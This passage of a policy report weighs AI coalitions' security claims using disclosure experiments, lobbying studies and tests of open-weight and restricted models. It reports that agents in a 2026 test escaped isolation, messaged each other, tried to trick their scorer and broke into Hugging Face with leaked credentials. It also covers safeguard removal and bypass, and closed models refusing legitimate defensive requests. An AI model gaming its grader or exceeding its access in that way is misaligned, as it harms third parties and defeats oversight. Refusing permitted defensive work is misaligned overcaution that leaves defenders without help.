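| Listener's earnings | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |
| Adviser's earnings | $1.69 | $1.50 | $1.86 |

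Disclosure made the advice more biased and the listeners' errors larger, and neither change is likely to be due to chance. The evidence that disclosure reduced listeners' earnings is borderline.

Listeners discounted the advice, but not enough. When the conflict was disclosed, the advice was $7.68 higher than in the group with shared interests and the guesses were $3.93 higher, so the guesses reflected about half of the bias. Without disclosure, they reflected about 70% of it. Disclosure therefore made listeners discount the advice more, but advisers exaggerated so much more that the effect on the guesses was no smaller.

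The coin experiment had a flaw. Nearly everyone underestimated the value of the jars, which held $18.16 on average, so an exaggeration could push a guess towards the truth and a listener who discounted the advice could end up further from it. Cain and colleagues repeated the experiment with 261 people and the sale prices of four houses near their university, which participants estimated more accurately. Each listener kept the same adviser for all four rounds, and advisers had to write out the disclosure by hand.

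Advisers who shared their listeners' interests suggested house values of about $204,000 on average. Those with a hidden conflict suggested $236,000, and those who had to disclose it suggested $255,000, although all three groups privately valued the houses at roughly $203,000. Listeners who knew about the conflict again absorbed slightly more than half of the bias. They earned $0.87 per house, compared with $1.37 for listeners who didn't know and $1.86 for those whose advisers shared their interests.

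### Why a warning can make advice worse

Cain and colleagues offer two reasons why advisers exaggerated more after disclosure. The first is strategic, since an adviser who wants to raise the listener's guess by $4 and expects the listener to discount half of any exaggeration has to exaggerate by $8. The second is "moral licensing", in which advisers feel less guilty about misleading someone who has had fair warning. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore tested both mechanisms in later experiments, reported in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011).

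The listeners in Crawford and Sobel's model know the size of the adviser's bias, so extra exaggeration would not fool them. The students learned from the disclosure only which way the bias ran. To correct for it fully, they would have had to guess that the average adviser was adding about $7 to a private estimate.

People also find it hard to ignore a number once they have heard it. Cain and Moore asked 112 students to estimate quantities such as the population of the United States, then about 281 million. Some students first saw the figure 422 million, and others saw 141 million. Their answers followed these figures closely, even when a note warned that someone had chosen the figure to make them answer too high or too low. In a mock trial that Cain cites, jurors who heard a plaintiff ask for $15 million to $50 million awarded a median of $15 million. When the plaintiff asked for $50 million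 to $150 million, the median was $50 million, although the judge had told jurors that such requests are not evidence. A trade group's estimate of lost sales, such as the $60 billion that companies cited in the encryption debate, could influence an official in the same way, even if she thinks it is inflated.

### When disclosure helps

Almost every policy on conflicts of interest relies on disclosure, as Loewenstein, Cain and Sah note in *The Limits of Transparency*, so researchers have looked for conditions in which it works. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, found mixed results in laboratory studies. In some, feedback, penalties or professional norms reduced the harm. But Cain and Banker argue that disclosure works best in experiments that make it unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying on purpose. Many people who speak for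 AI companies believe what they say, so listeners have fewer signs that anything is wrong.

Competition may help more than disclosure. In *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, Deck and Tracy also used coin jars but gave advisers a reputation to protect. They concluded that mandatory disclosure can make the problem worse and may be unnecessary when advisers compete for clients. Coalitions compete for officials' attention too, but an official can't dismiss a coalition the way a client can dismiss a financial adviser, because the coalition can keep submitting comments even if she doesn't trust it.

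In one experiment in the 2011 paper, listeners discounted biased advice better when they saw it side by side with unbiased advice. This suggests that officials could make the same comparison, but they would need a source of unbiased advice, and two coalitions with opposite interests are only a partial substitute.

### Doctors and company-funded trials

Doctors face a similar problem when they read research that a drug company has paid for. Aaron Kesselheim and colleagues studied this in *A Randomized Study of How Physicians Interpret Research Funding Disclosures* (2012). According to NEJM's *Why I Applaud the Skeptical Physicians* (2012), 269 specialists in internal medicine read abstracts of three invented trials of three invented drugs. The researchers randomly varied each trial's rigour (high, medium or low), for example by changing its size and whether it was blinded. They also varied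 the funding note, which named either a drug company or the National Institutes of Health (NIH, the US government's medical research agency), or was missing.

The physicians trusted rigorous trials more. But company funding reduced their confidence by nearly 30% compared with no funding note, and by about half compared with NIH funding, American Medical News (2012) reported. These figures are changes in odds, so the changes in probability are smaller. A 50% chance of trusting a result would fall to about 42% in the first case and to about a third in the second. Kesselheim told Medical Xpress (2012) that the physicians marked down strong and weak trials by similar amounts. This worried the researchers, who thought that a trial's rigour should matter more than its funding, according to the Petrie-Flom Center (2012).

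The physicians knew that the trials were invented and that the study was about funding, which may have made them more suspicious than usual. Two later experiments concealed their purpose and found much less discounting.

Buffel du Vaure, Boutron and colleagues (2014), in *Reporting funding source or conflict of interest in abstracts*, gave 354 French general practitioners real abstracts of company-funded trials that favoured the drug. Naming the funder raised the doctors' average confidence by 0.2 points on a scale from 0 to 10. Naming both the funder and the researchers' conflicts of interest lowered it by 0.4 points, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The study was only large enough to detect a big effect, so the doctors may still have applied a small discount.

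In *The effects of industry funding and positive outcomes*, Tijdink, Smulders and colleagues (2019) sent 395 Dutch psychiatrists an abstract about an invented drug. The psychiatrists rated its credibility 4.6 out of 10 when it said a company had paid for the trial and 4.8 when it mentioned no funding. They strongly agreed, averaging 8 out of 10, that drug companies can influence results, but they did not apply this belief to the abstract.

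The psychiatrists did discount good news, rating trials that favoured the new drug less credible (4.3) than trials that did not (5.1). An unfavourable result should have been especially credible when the drug's maker paid for the trial, because it went against the company's interest, but the gap between good and bad news was about the same with or without company funding. Psychiatrists who had recently met a drug company's representative also rated the abstract about 0.6 points more credible. Either the meetings made them more trusting, or trusting psychiatrists agree to more meetings. Officials who often meet lobbyists may show the same pattern for either reason.

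### How large a discount the evidence supports

These experiments show how much readers discount company-funded research, but not how much they should. The best available benchmark is *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 Cochrane review by Andreas Lundh and colleagues. It combines 75 papers that compared company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. The papers covered more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*.

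Sponsored studies were 1.34 times as likely as independent ones to reach conclusions that favoured the sponsor's product (95% confidence interval 1.19 to 1.51). If 50 of every 100 independent studies reached favourable conclusions, about 67 of every 100 sponsored ones would. Sponsored studies were also 1.27 times as likely to report favourable results, and their conclusions agreed with their results less often.

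The usual checks for weak methods did not explain the difference, because sponsored studies did about as well as others on most of them and better on blinding. This supports the scepticism of Kesselheim's physicians, since a reader who judged trials only by their visible rigour would miss whatever makes sponsored studies more favourable. Medical Xpress (2017) lists several ways a sponsor can influence a study, including by choosing its question and which results to publish, and an abstract may not show any of them.

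The ratio can't be converted directly into a discount, because sponsored studies may be more favourable for innocent reasons. Suppose that half of new drugs work, and that independent studies favour 80% of those that work and 20% of those that don't. A reader should then be 80% sure that a drug works after one favourable independent study. There are two simple ways to explain why 67% of sponsored studies are favourable instead of 50%:

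- If all the extra favourable conclusions are about drugs that don't work, the reader should be only 60% sure after a favourable sponsored study.
- If sponsors study drugs just as honestly but choose more promising ones to test, the reader should be 94% sure.

If confidence worked like a probability, the discount that physicians in Kesselheim's study applied would reduce 80% confidence to 74%. That is well inside the range, so the benchmark can't show whether they discounted too much or too little. The Cochrane review concluded that sponsorship biases research, which points to the lower part of the range.

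Favourable results are even more common in highly cited trials. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* found that 92% of trials funded only by companies favoured the sponsor's product, compared with 80% of those with mixed funding. Because favourable results attract citations, these figures probably overstate the rate for all trials.

### Experiments with politicians

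Politicians deal with interested advisers every week and might be better at discounting them. In *Unreliable yet influential?* (2026), Cruz reports a 2022 survey of about 300 Chilean politicians, from local councillors to members of Congress. On a seven-point scale, they gave interest groups an average trust score of 4.3, compared with 5.5 for an academic and a government agency. An association of private banks scored lowest, at 3.6.

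Cruz then asked the politicians to rate three invented policies after reading a short brief on each. The versions of each brief differed only in who argued against the policy. If politicians discounted interest groups, they should have rated a policy lower when a source they trusted criticised it. Cruz found no reliable difference. For example, a plan to expand nuclear energy scored 3.8 out of 10 when the government agency criticised it and 4.3 when an environmental group did, a gap that could be due to chance.

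This looks like the Dutch psychiatrists' failure to apply what they believed, but the experiment had no group that read the policies without the criticism, so it can't show whether the criticism persuaded anyone. If the criticism persuaded nobody, its source could not have mattered. Cruz also warns that the briefs may have been too short to change minds, and that repeated lobbying could have a different effect.

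*The Limits of Lobbying* (Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer, 2023) reports experiments with real lobbyists and bills in two American state legislatures. In one experiment, a disabled veteran who campaigned for other veterans briefed some legislators in person, while a nonpartisan staff member gave others the same information. Legislators publicly backed 16% of bills without a briefing, 14% after the campaigner's briefing and 27% after the staff member's.

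Camp and colleagues conclude that legislators are cautious about information from lobbyists. However, the staff member in their experiment happened to brief legislators on more popular bills. After the researchers adjusted for this, the estimated increase in support from the briefing was only 4 percentage points, with a standard error of 3.1, so it could be due to chance. The evidence for the staff member's influence comes partly from an earlier experiment in the same legislature.

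In the other three experiments, lobbyists for colleges sent research to about 200 legislators and asked them to post their support on Twitter. The research had no detectable effect, but hardly any legislators posted, whether or not they had received it. Two of these experiments tested repeated contact over two years. Legislators who had received nothing made two posts (a support rate of 2.4%), and those who had received the research in both years made one (1.2%). That is too few posts to tell whether repeated contact helps a lobbyist.

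*The Democratic Dilemma among Elites* (2025) found that legislators were no better at learning than the public, but seemed to hold accurate beliefs about a policy by the time they voted. If so, their good decisions may depend more on their institutions than on their own judgement, because colleagues and procedures may correct errors they would make alone.

No experiment seems to have tested how officials discount claims about AI policy. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) found that five of the seventeen people who wrote an article calling for evidence-based AI policy had undisclosed ties to companies, including Meta and Databricks, and suggested that policymakers might have read the article very differently if they had known. The experiments with psychiatrists and Chilean politicians make that less certain, because both groups distrusted interested sources in general but still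 gave their arguments similar weight.

### What does not carry over to officials

The coin and house experiments compared listeners who knew about a conflict of interest with listeners who did not. Officials already know that NVIDIA sells chips, so another disclosure would probably change little. It is more relevant that listeners who knew about the conflict still absorbed about half of the bias. That figure comes from students guessing a number for a few dollars, so it does not justify cutting a coalition's estimates by any particular percentage.

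Repeated dealings could make officials better or worse at discounting than the students were. Cain suggests that disclosure may help experienced people such as managers in government agencies, who can learn how far to discount, but he did not test any such people. In the house experiment, participants learned the true prices after two of the rounds and showed no sign of improving, though two rounds gave them little chance to learn. Officials receive advice many more times, but they rarely find out the true answer. Coalitions also learn from experience, and they often have more time than officials to study which arguments worked.

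The student advisers acted alone, but a coalition writes its advice as a group. Cain reviews experiments in which groups cooperated less with outsiders than individuals did and made less generous offers when dividing money. He infers that groups of advisers may give more self-interested advice, which would make the student results too optimistic. But an official usually has staff and hears from opposing coalitions, while each student could consult only one adviser.

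The medical benchmark is the least applicable to AI security. Lundh and colleagues could calculate a ratio because there were thousands of independent trials as well as sponsored ones, and most measured success in similar ways. AI security has no comparable collection of company and independent studies, so nobody can yet say whether a coalition's favourable findings deserve a larger or smaller discount than a drug company's.

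## Independent tests of the coalitions' security claims

An official who can get a security claim tested doesn't need to discount it for commercial bias. Most of the coalitions' policy requests about open weights and restricted access rest on four factual claims, and outsiders have tested parts of each: that defenders need open models, that open weights carry extra risk, that some models are too dangerous for general release, and that wider access helps defenders more than attackers.

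Fully independent tests are rare because outsiders usually need a company's permission to see the relevant data. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four levels of assurance for such tests. At the lowest level, which the paper considers the best of current practice, auditors still rely heavily on information from the company. The top two levels are not yet feasible. The paper also recommends that auditors disclose their financial ties so that readers can evaluate both the auditors and their tests.

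### Whether defenders need open models

The evidence partly supports this claim. NVIDIA bases it on the break-in of July 2026 at Hugging Face, the platform where developers share models.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs the attack from OpenAI's records. On 8 July OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of how well models can exploit known software flaws. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. OpenAI had accidentally given many of them impossible tasks, and they looked for a way to trick the program that scored them. Some reasoned that data stored at Hugging Face might reveal how the scoring worked. On 10 July one agent found working Hugging Face credentials on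 the internet, and by the next afternoon agents were running commands on the company's servers. About 700 agents took part in the attack.

Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They took no payment from OpenAI, spent six days at its offices and received more than a thousand unredacted transcripts. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, but they write that it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where noted. They investigated the attackers but not the defence. Hugging Face is the main source on the usefulness of open models.

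According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company's language-model-based monitoring system flagged the intrusion. The security team then wanted to use a model to analyse a log of more than 17,000 of the attacker's actions. The team first tried closed models, but their safeguards blocked the requests, which were full of real attack commands. Fortune (2026) later reported that these were Anthropic's models. The team instead ran GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on its own servers. The analysis took hours instead of the usual days, and the team did not have to send the stolen credentials in the log outside the company.

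Hugging Face has an obvious interest in this story. Its business depends on open models, and its chief executive, Clem Delangue, had already spoken out against restricting them, as Forlini (2026) notes in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*. Its account is more credible because the company weakened its own case by writing that the episode was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models", and because OpenAI (2026), which sells closed models, confirmed that Hugging Face had begun reconstructing the attack with open-source models before the two companies made contact.

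NVIDIA overstates GLM 5.2's role when it writes that Hugging Face used the model to "contain the intrusion". Hugging Face credits the model with the analysis, but its staff closed the security holes, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the credentials. The attack was also fading by itself. Wijk and colleagues found that activity against Hugging Face dropped sharply on 12 July, partly because many agents had reached the end of their runs. GLM 5.2 clearly made the investigation faster, but the incident can't show that the damage would have been worse without it.

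Refusals of this kind were not new. For *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026), Campbell, Kale and colleagues collected 2,390 requests that students had sent to AI models while defending live computer systems in a national competition. Every request was legitimate, but the models refused or deflected 12.2% of them. The rate was 19.5% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 10.2% for GPT-4o and 6.6% for the open-weight Llama 3.3. It was also higher when students said they had permission, at 21.8% compared with 11.6% for other requests. When the researchers removed the statement of permission from those requests, the rate fell to 13.7%. Attackers also claim to have permission, so the models may have learned to treat such statements as a warning sign.

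The researchers work for Scale AI. Meta, which develops Llama, bought nearly half of Scale AI in 2025. The figures are also out of date, since all three models are from 2024. None of those models refused to analyse logs, whereas newer safeguards prevented Hugging Face from doing so.

Vetted access to a closed model might have met part of Hugging Face's need. In July, Anthropic let customers apply to have some of its cyber safeguards relaxed, but only on its Opus and Sonnet models. According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, the security team had tried Opus and Fable. OpenAI admitted Hugging Face to its vetted programme only after the attack. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes broader terms, in force since October, that let even individual researchers apply for help with incident response and malware analysis. The table compares the options.

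| What Hugging Face needed | Open-weight model on its own servers | Closed model, ordinary access | Closed model, vetted access on the October terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help with real attack commands | Yes | Refused | Probably, though some refusals remain |
| Stolen credentials stay inside the company | Yes | No | No, and Anthropic normally retains the data |
| Available during the attack | Yes, with enough hardware | Yes | Only if already approved; Anthropic aims to decide within two days |

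A company that had applied in advance could probably have done the analysis with a closed model, but would have had to send its logs to someone else. An open-weight model is hard to replace for organisations that can't do that, such as some hospitals and defence contractors, while either kind of model would work for others.

The incident supports a narrower claim than the coalition's. The model that helped Hugging Face was already public, so the incident doesn't show that developers must also publish their most capable future models. Many defenders also want closed models. Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026) reports that security executives at companies including Adobe, Zoom and Sophos asked the government to reverse its June decision to cut off Anthropic's newest models. The model that helped Hugging Face was also Chinese, so the incident is better evidence against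 a ban on Chinese models than for subsidies to American ones.

### Whether open weights carry extra risk

The evidence supports this claim, although nobody has measured how much harm the extra risk causes.

Part of the claim needs no experiment, because both sides accept that a developer can't deactivate a model once it has published the weights. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the prototype that had taken part, which was possible because the model was unreleased. The signatories of the July open letter, quoted by Cybersecurity Dive, grant that open weights pose "real and distinct risks" because anyone can modify a released model.

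The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that doesn't sell models, has tested whether people can remove a model's safeguards. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, reports AISI's 2025 finding that existing ways of making safeguards tamper-resistant were inadequate and that users could strip the safeguards quickly and with little effort. Gomes, an adviser to a regional government in Brazil, argues against restricting open weights, so he had no reason to exaggerate the finding.

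He also points out that closed models have the same weakness if their developers let customers retrain them, as many do. But a closed developer can still watch for misuse and cancel the customer's account. Closed weights still don't guarantee safety, since the models that attacked Hugging Face belonged to a closed lab that had reduced their refusals for a test.

How much risk a release adds depends on what people can already download. The first open model that can help with a certain kind of attack adds a lot of risk because it gives attackers something they could not get before, while a sixth adds little. A coalition's claim that most open releases are harmless and a lab's warning that one of them might not be can therefore both be true.

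The same reasoning implies limits on what a restriction can achieve. In June 2026 the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, warned that AI was speeding up cyber threats. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, infers that the agencies no longer think it possible to keep powerful hacking abilities from malicious users. If he is right, holding back a closed model or banning an open one only delays those users, and the value of the delay depends on what defenders do with it.

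### Whether some models are too dangerous for general release

Independent tests confirm that Claude Mythos Preview was a large advance in hacking ability, but they don't show that selling it to everyone would have caused unacceptable harm.

Anthropic's April 2026 announcement covered two skills: finding flaws in software and building exploits, which are working attacks that use those flaws. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), from the research non-profit Epoch AI, examined the two skills separately. Epoch AI had no obvious reason to flatter Anthropic, since OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, had once paid it to create a mathematics benchmark.

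To assess models on exploits, Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks into one index and compared each model with the trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months), and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Some sceptics had found the two models equal, but Epoch AI explains that they had often compared GPT-5.5 with an earlier, weaker version of Mythos Preview, or used tests on which both models scored near the maximum. Several of the scores in the index came from the labs' own reports, so it is not fully independent of the labs.

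Government tests also found stronger cyber capabilities. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* calls the model "a step up over previous frontier models", especially in simulated attacks with many stages. On one simulated network, Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in three of ten attempts, while every other model failed all ten. In November 2025, AISI estimated that cyber capabilities doubled every eight months, and in February 2026 it shortened the estimate to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both exceeded even the faster pace, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*.

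The evidence about finding flaws is weaker. Across 21 organisations, the number of serious flaws on record was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in free use of its models, and Epoch AI notes that older models might have found many of the same flaws with that much spending. The maintainers of curl, which is heavily audited open-source software, had already used several AI tools. Mythos Preview produced five findings for them, one of which was a real but minor vulnerability.

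Anthropic meant Project Glasswing to give defenders a head start, so the number of flaws fixed is a fair test of what the restriction achieved. Anthropic publishes running totals for open-source software, and the security firm VulnCheck has compared them with Anthropic's public ledger of individual flaws.

| | 22 May 2026 | Early September | November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | about 2,500 | 5,087 |
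| Patched, by Anthropic's total | 97 | 421 | 629 |
| Marked as fixed in the ledger, by VulnCheck's count | – | 202 | 217 |

The May totals come from a message on the security mailing list Openwall (2026), and Anthropic's November totals come from its disclosure dashboard (Anthropic, 2026). Garrity (2026) made VulnCheck's September count in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, and Infosecurity Magazine reported the later count in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (November 2026).

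Garrity calculated that maintainers had fixed only 0.8% of the 26,153 findings Anthropic had announced by September. This makes the programme look worse than it was, because most of those findings were unchecked candidates that no maintainer had heard about. The share of reported flaws that maintainers had fixed is a better measure, and by Anthropic's total it was 12% in November. That share still includes recent reports, which maintainers had less time to fix. But even if all 629 patches were for flaws Anthropic had reported by 22 May, maintainers would have fixed only 39% of those flaws more than five months later.

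People caused more of the delay than the models did. Anthropic writes that human review limits how quickly it can report flaws, and volunteers maintain many of the projects. Defenders had patched very few of the open-source flaws when the two-month head start ended with the launch of Claude Fable 5 in June. The totals leave out repairs that companies such as Amazon and Palo Alto Networks made to their own products, so the programme may have done better overall.

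VulnCheck sells data about vulnerabilities and benefits when customers doubt other people's numbers. Its count is still trustworthy on this point because anyone can repeat it from the same ledger. Garrity also found that Claude rated 91.5% of the findings high or critical, while the maintainers gave those ratings to only 51.3% of the same findings. Outside firms confirmed that 94% of the findings they reviewed were real, but Anthropic had engaged those firms. Schneier (2026), a cryptographer, complained in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* that the company was asking the public to trust it. The ledger partly addresses this complaint because it contains a digital fingerprint of each unpublished finding, which outsiders can later use to check that Anthropic didn't alter the details.

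These tests measure what a model can do, but how dangerous it would be on general sale also depends on its safeguards. According to Security Affairs, Anthropic had said that no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough to prevent misuse of a model like Mythos Preview. Within days of the June launch, the government received reports that users could bypass the new model's cyber safeguards, which Forlini gives as the reason for the export controls.

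The best evidence of danger came by accident, when GPT-5.6 Sol helped break into Hugging Face, a real company that nobody had told it to attack. The model was running with reduced safeguards and alongside a stronger prototype, while OpenAI was also preparing to release it to customers with its safeguards on. The break-in is a good reason not to release such a model without safeguards, but it doesn't settle whether a lab can safely sell one with them. No test has compared the harm from a restricted launch with the harm from an open one.

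### Whether wider access helps defenders more than attackers

This claim remains untested, and whether it holds probably differs between cyber security and biology. Anthropic's Dario Amodei rejected it when he declined to sign the open letter, writing that the opposite was at least as likely. Neither he nor the signatories gave test results to support their views.

In cyber security, the same AI model can help both attackers and defenders, because both look for the same flaws. Defenders have the advantage that one patch can protect every user who installs it, but an attacker needs to find only one user who hasn't installed it.

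An invented example shows why speed matters more than access. Suppose attackers need 50 days to build an exploit after a flaw becomes public, and users need 40 days to get and install the patch, so users are safe with ten days to spare. If AI cuts the attackers' time to 15 days and patching still takes 40, users are exposed for 25 days, even though both sides have the same model. If AI also cuts patching to ten days, users are safe again. The slow repairs under Project Glasswing suggest that, in 2026, AI had sped up finding flaws much more than fixing them.

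Records of real attacks show no disaster so far. According to VulnCheck's *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report* (2026), attackers had exploited 14 of the 1,061 flaws found with AI tools, or 1.3%. For all flaws published in the first half of 2026, the figure was 1.4%, down from 1.9% a year earlier. *AI finds plenty of security flaws* (Joos, 2026) reports that Project Glasswing had led to 126 published entries, with one confirmed attack. But a smaller share of a rapidly growing total can still mean more attacks, and attackers are getting faster. Half of the flaws they exploit now come under attack within 80 days of disclosure, down from 120 the year before.

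Recorded Future (2026), which sells threat intelligence, similarly found that most attacks involving AI in early 2026 improved on existing methods rather than replacing them with fully autonomous operations. This finding is somewhat more credible because security vendors benefit from alarm. Neither company's figures show what would happen if access were wide, because they cover months when the best hacking models were restricted or had safeguards.

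The security record of open-source software, which advocates of open models often cite, is less favourable than they suggest. In *Is Open Source Security a Myth?* (2011), the information systems researcher Guido Schryen compared published flaws in widely used open and closed programs. He found no significant difference in how severe the flaws were or how well the makers patched them, and a maker's policy mattered more than whether its code was public.

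Ross Anderson, the critic of trusted computing, had offered a theoretical explanation in *Security in Open versus Closed Systems* (2002). Hiding the code makes flaws harder for attackers to find, but also harder for testers, so more flaws remain when the product goes on sale. In his model the two effects cancel out, so openness helps one side only if something upsets the balance, such as a large group of people looking for flaws to fix.

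The AI model Mythos Preview found flaws that had survived for years in public code, so the right to inspect code doesn't guarantee that anyone will inspect it well. It found almost nothing in curl, which many people and tools had already searched. Public code seems safer when somebody pays for the inspection, which supports the coalition's request for shared datasets and testing tools more than its request for freedom to publish model weights.

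Model weights also differ from code. A programmer can read code and see what it does, but can learn very little from reading a model's billions of numbers, so researchers have to study the model mainly through experiments. And while users want the new version when a software company fixes a flaw, people who want to misuse a model will keep the old version after its developer fixes the safeguards.

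The case for wide access is weaker in biology. Amodei argues that a capable model might help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly and with widely available materials, while a defence takes years even in the best case. The 2020 pandemic supports his point about defence. Scientists published the virus's genetic sequence in January, regulators authorised the first vaccines in December, and much of the world waited far longer for doses. Unlike a software patch, a vaccine needs trials, factories and people to give the injections, and AI can speed up only some of that work.

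The first half of his argument is harder to check, and Anthropic gains if officials believe it. In *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (2024), researchers at RAND, a non-profit research organisation, had teams plan imaginary attacks with and without the chatbots of the time, and found no significant difference in how workable the plans were. Those models were much weaker than today's, so the result is poor evidence about a model released in 2026. Governments can repeat such exercises before each new model is released, without having to publish the details. Until they run these tests, an official could reasonably accept the coalition's argument about access for a model that finds software flaws but withhold judgement on one that might help to make a pathogen.

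## Procedures for weighing a coalition's recommendations

Officials often have to answer a coalition before anyone has run the tests that would settle its claims. Governments and standards bodies already have rules to keep one interest from dominating a committee and to disclose who paid for advice. Most of these rules don't cover what AI coalitions do, but an official can borrow from them.

### Balance rules

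The American National Standards Institute (ANSI) accredits the organisations that write American national standards. Under its historical criteria for balance, no category of interest should fill more than a third of the seats on a body that deals with safety standards, or a majority of the seats on any other body (ANSI, 2021). ANSI can ask these organisations for evidence that they tried to recruit the missing groups, so in practice the criteria are closer to a duty to recruit than to a fixed limit.

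Some standards bodies combine the one-third limit with disclosure. AARST (2026), which writes radon standards, tells anyone who asks whom each committee member represents and who sponsors them. Such a rule would have helped the IEEE's wireless group, where consultants could vote without making clear which company they worked for.

ANSI's current requirements open participation to everyone with a direct and material interest and forbid "undue financial barriers" (ANSI, 2025). ANSI enforces these rules partly through self-reporting. Standards developers had to return a form by 9 March confirming that they complied, or risk losing their accreditation (ANSI, 2026).

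*Balance Requirements for Standards Development Organizations* (Baron, Contreras and Larouche, 2021) traces balance rules to antitrust law, trade law, public procurement and institutional norms. Procurement matters because governments buy so much. Circular A-119, a White House policy revised in 2016, directs federal agencies to use voluntary consensus standards instead of writing their own, unless that would be unlawful or impractical. The bodies that write these standards must be open and balanced, with no single interest dominating their decisions. But agencies may also use other standards, so a specification from a one-sided consortium can still enter a federal contract.

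The closest American rule for policy advice is the Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972, which requires an agency's advisory committees to be "fairly balanced in terms of the points of view represented". The Act covers committees that the government sets up or uses as its own, so it doesn't cover a coalition that forms itself and then writes to an agency. Courts have disagreed about whether anyone can sue over a lack of balance. Committee members appointed as "representatives" of an interest don't go through the usual conflict-of-interest checks. In 2004 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that some agencies had appointed experts as representatives when they wanted the experts' own judgement.

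Little direct evidence shows whether balanced committees give better advice. The dispute over plastic conduit showed that a balance rule protects only the votes to which it applies.

### Disclosure rules

Other rules let an interested group say what it likes but make it reveal who is behind it.

| Rule | What a coalition has to reveal | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| US Lobbying Disclosure Act | The issues it lobbies on, its spending, and organisations that pay more than $5,000 a quarter towards the lobbying and help to direct it | Testimony, public comments and published statements don't count as lobbying contacts |
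| EU Transparency Register | Its members, the laws it tries to influence and its estimated yearly costs | Most contacts with junior officials |
| US Supreme Court Rule 37.6, on briefs from outside groups | Whether a party to the case helped to write or pay for the brief, and any other outsider who paid | The group's own members can pay without being named |

American lobbying law doesn't cover Meserole's testimony, the Forum's comments on the national AI plan or the alliance's founding statement. An AI coalition can therefore make all its requests in public, truthfully say it doesn't lobby, and never report who paid for the work.

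GAO audits lobbyists' reports every year and has generally found that most lobbyists can document what they file. The European Court of Auditors concluded in 2024 that the EU register provides useful but limited information. These audits do not show whether officials change their minds after reading the disclosures, and the experiments with coin jars and doctors give little reason to expect that they do.

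The court rule's most useful idea for an official is to ask who wrote the text. In September, Huang (2026) mentioned in *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* that he had co-authored the July open letter on open weights. Officials who read the letter in July saw his name among many others. If they had known that the head of the leading chipmaker helped write it, they could have treated the later signatures as support for a supplier's text instead of as separate judgements.

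### Who directs the Open Secure AI Alliance

One commentator was troubled that a single company, NVIDIA, had largely directed the Open Secure AI Alliance. On 2 September the alliance moved to the Linux Foundation, which promised "neutral governance", according to Virtualization & Cloud Review's *NVIDIA-Founded Open Secure AI Alliance Moves to Linux Foundation* (2026).

The Linux Foundation is used to hosting competitors and has little reason to favour one member's software. But it does favour open models, and published its own case for open weights on the day the alliance began. It also has reason not to offend the closed labs, since Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were among the companies that gave it $12.5 million in March for open-source software security (Linux Foundation, 2026).

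The home page of the Open Secure AI Alliance gives no charter, fees, board or voting rules, so it is hard to tell who pays for the alliance or who votes in it. OpenSSF, a related project that works on the security of open-source software, shows one way the foundation arranges these things. Under its 2023 charter, premier members appoint representatives to the governing board and general members elect theirs. The board meets in private unless it decides otherwise. If the alliance has a similar charter, NVIDIA might have only one vote among many, but an official couldn't find out which members had opposed a policy statement.

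NVIDIA also has influence that doesn't depend on votes, since many members need its chips. It was one of five companies that led drafting of the alliance's incident-sharing proposal, SiliconANGLE reported. Another was Hugging Face, which NVIDIA agreed to buy for $12.93 billion the day after the alliance moved. Huang promises that Hugging Face will stay open to every developer's models and every company's chips. Stan (2026), in *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports*, describes a Justice Department inquiry into whether the purchase would let NVIDIA control a key distribution point for AI.

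The purchase also affects the alliance's best evidence, because Hugging Face is the main source on how an open model helped after the July break-in. Hugging Face published its account before the deal, so the account loses credibility only if the two companies were already negotiating when it was published. Huang writes that Hugging Face's chief executive approached him but doesn't say when. Officials should treat anything the two companies say about open models from now on as coming from one source.

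Whether the alliance is balanced depends on how an official groups its members. NVIDIA's updated list has 122 names. Safety committees traditionally divide their members into producers, users and people with a general interest. The alliance is badly unbalanced under that division, because more than 100 members sell computing, software, AI or security products, and only a few, such as Capital One, DoorDash, Uber and Visa, are mainly buyers. If chipmakers, cloud companies, software companies, security vendors and model developers each count as a separate interest, probably no group makes up more than a third of the members. Some members also share an owner, since Microsoft owns GitHub and IBM owns Red Hat.

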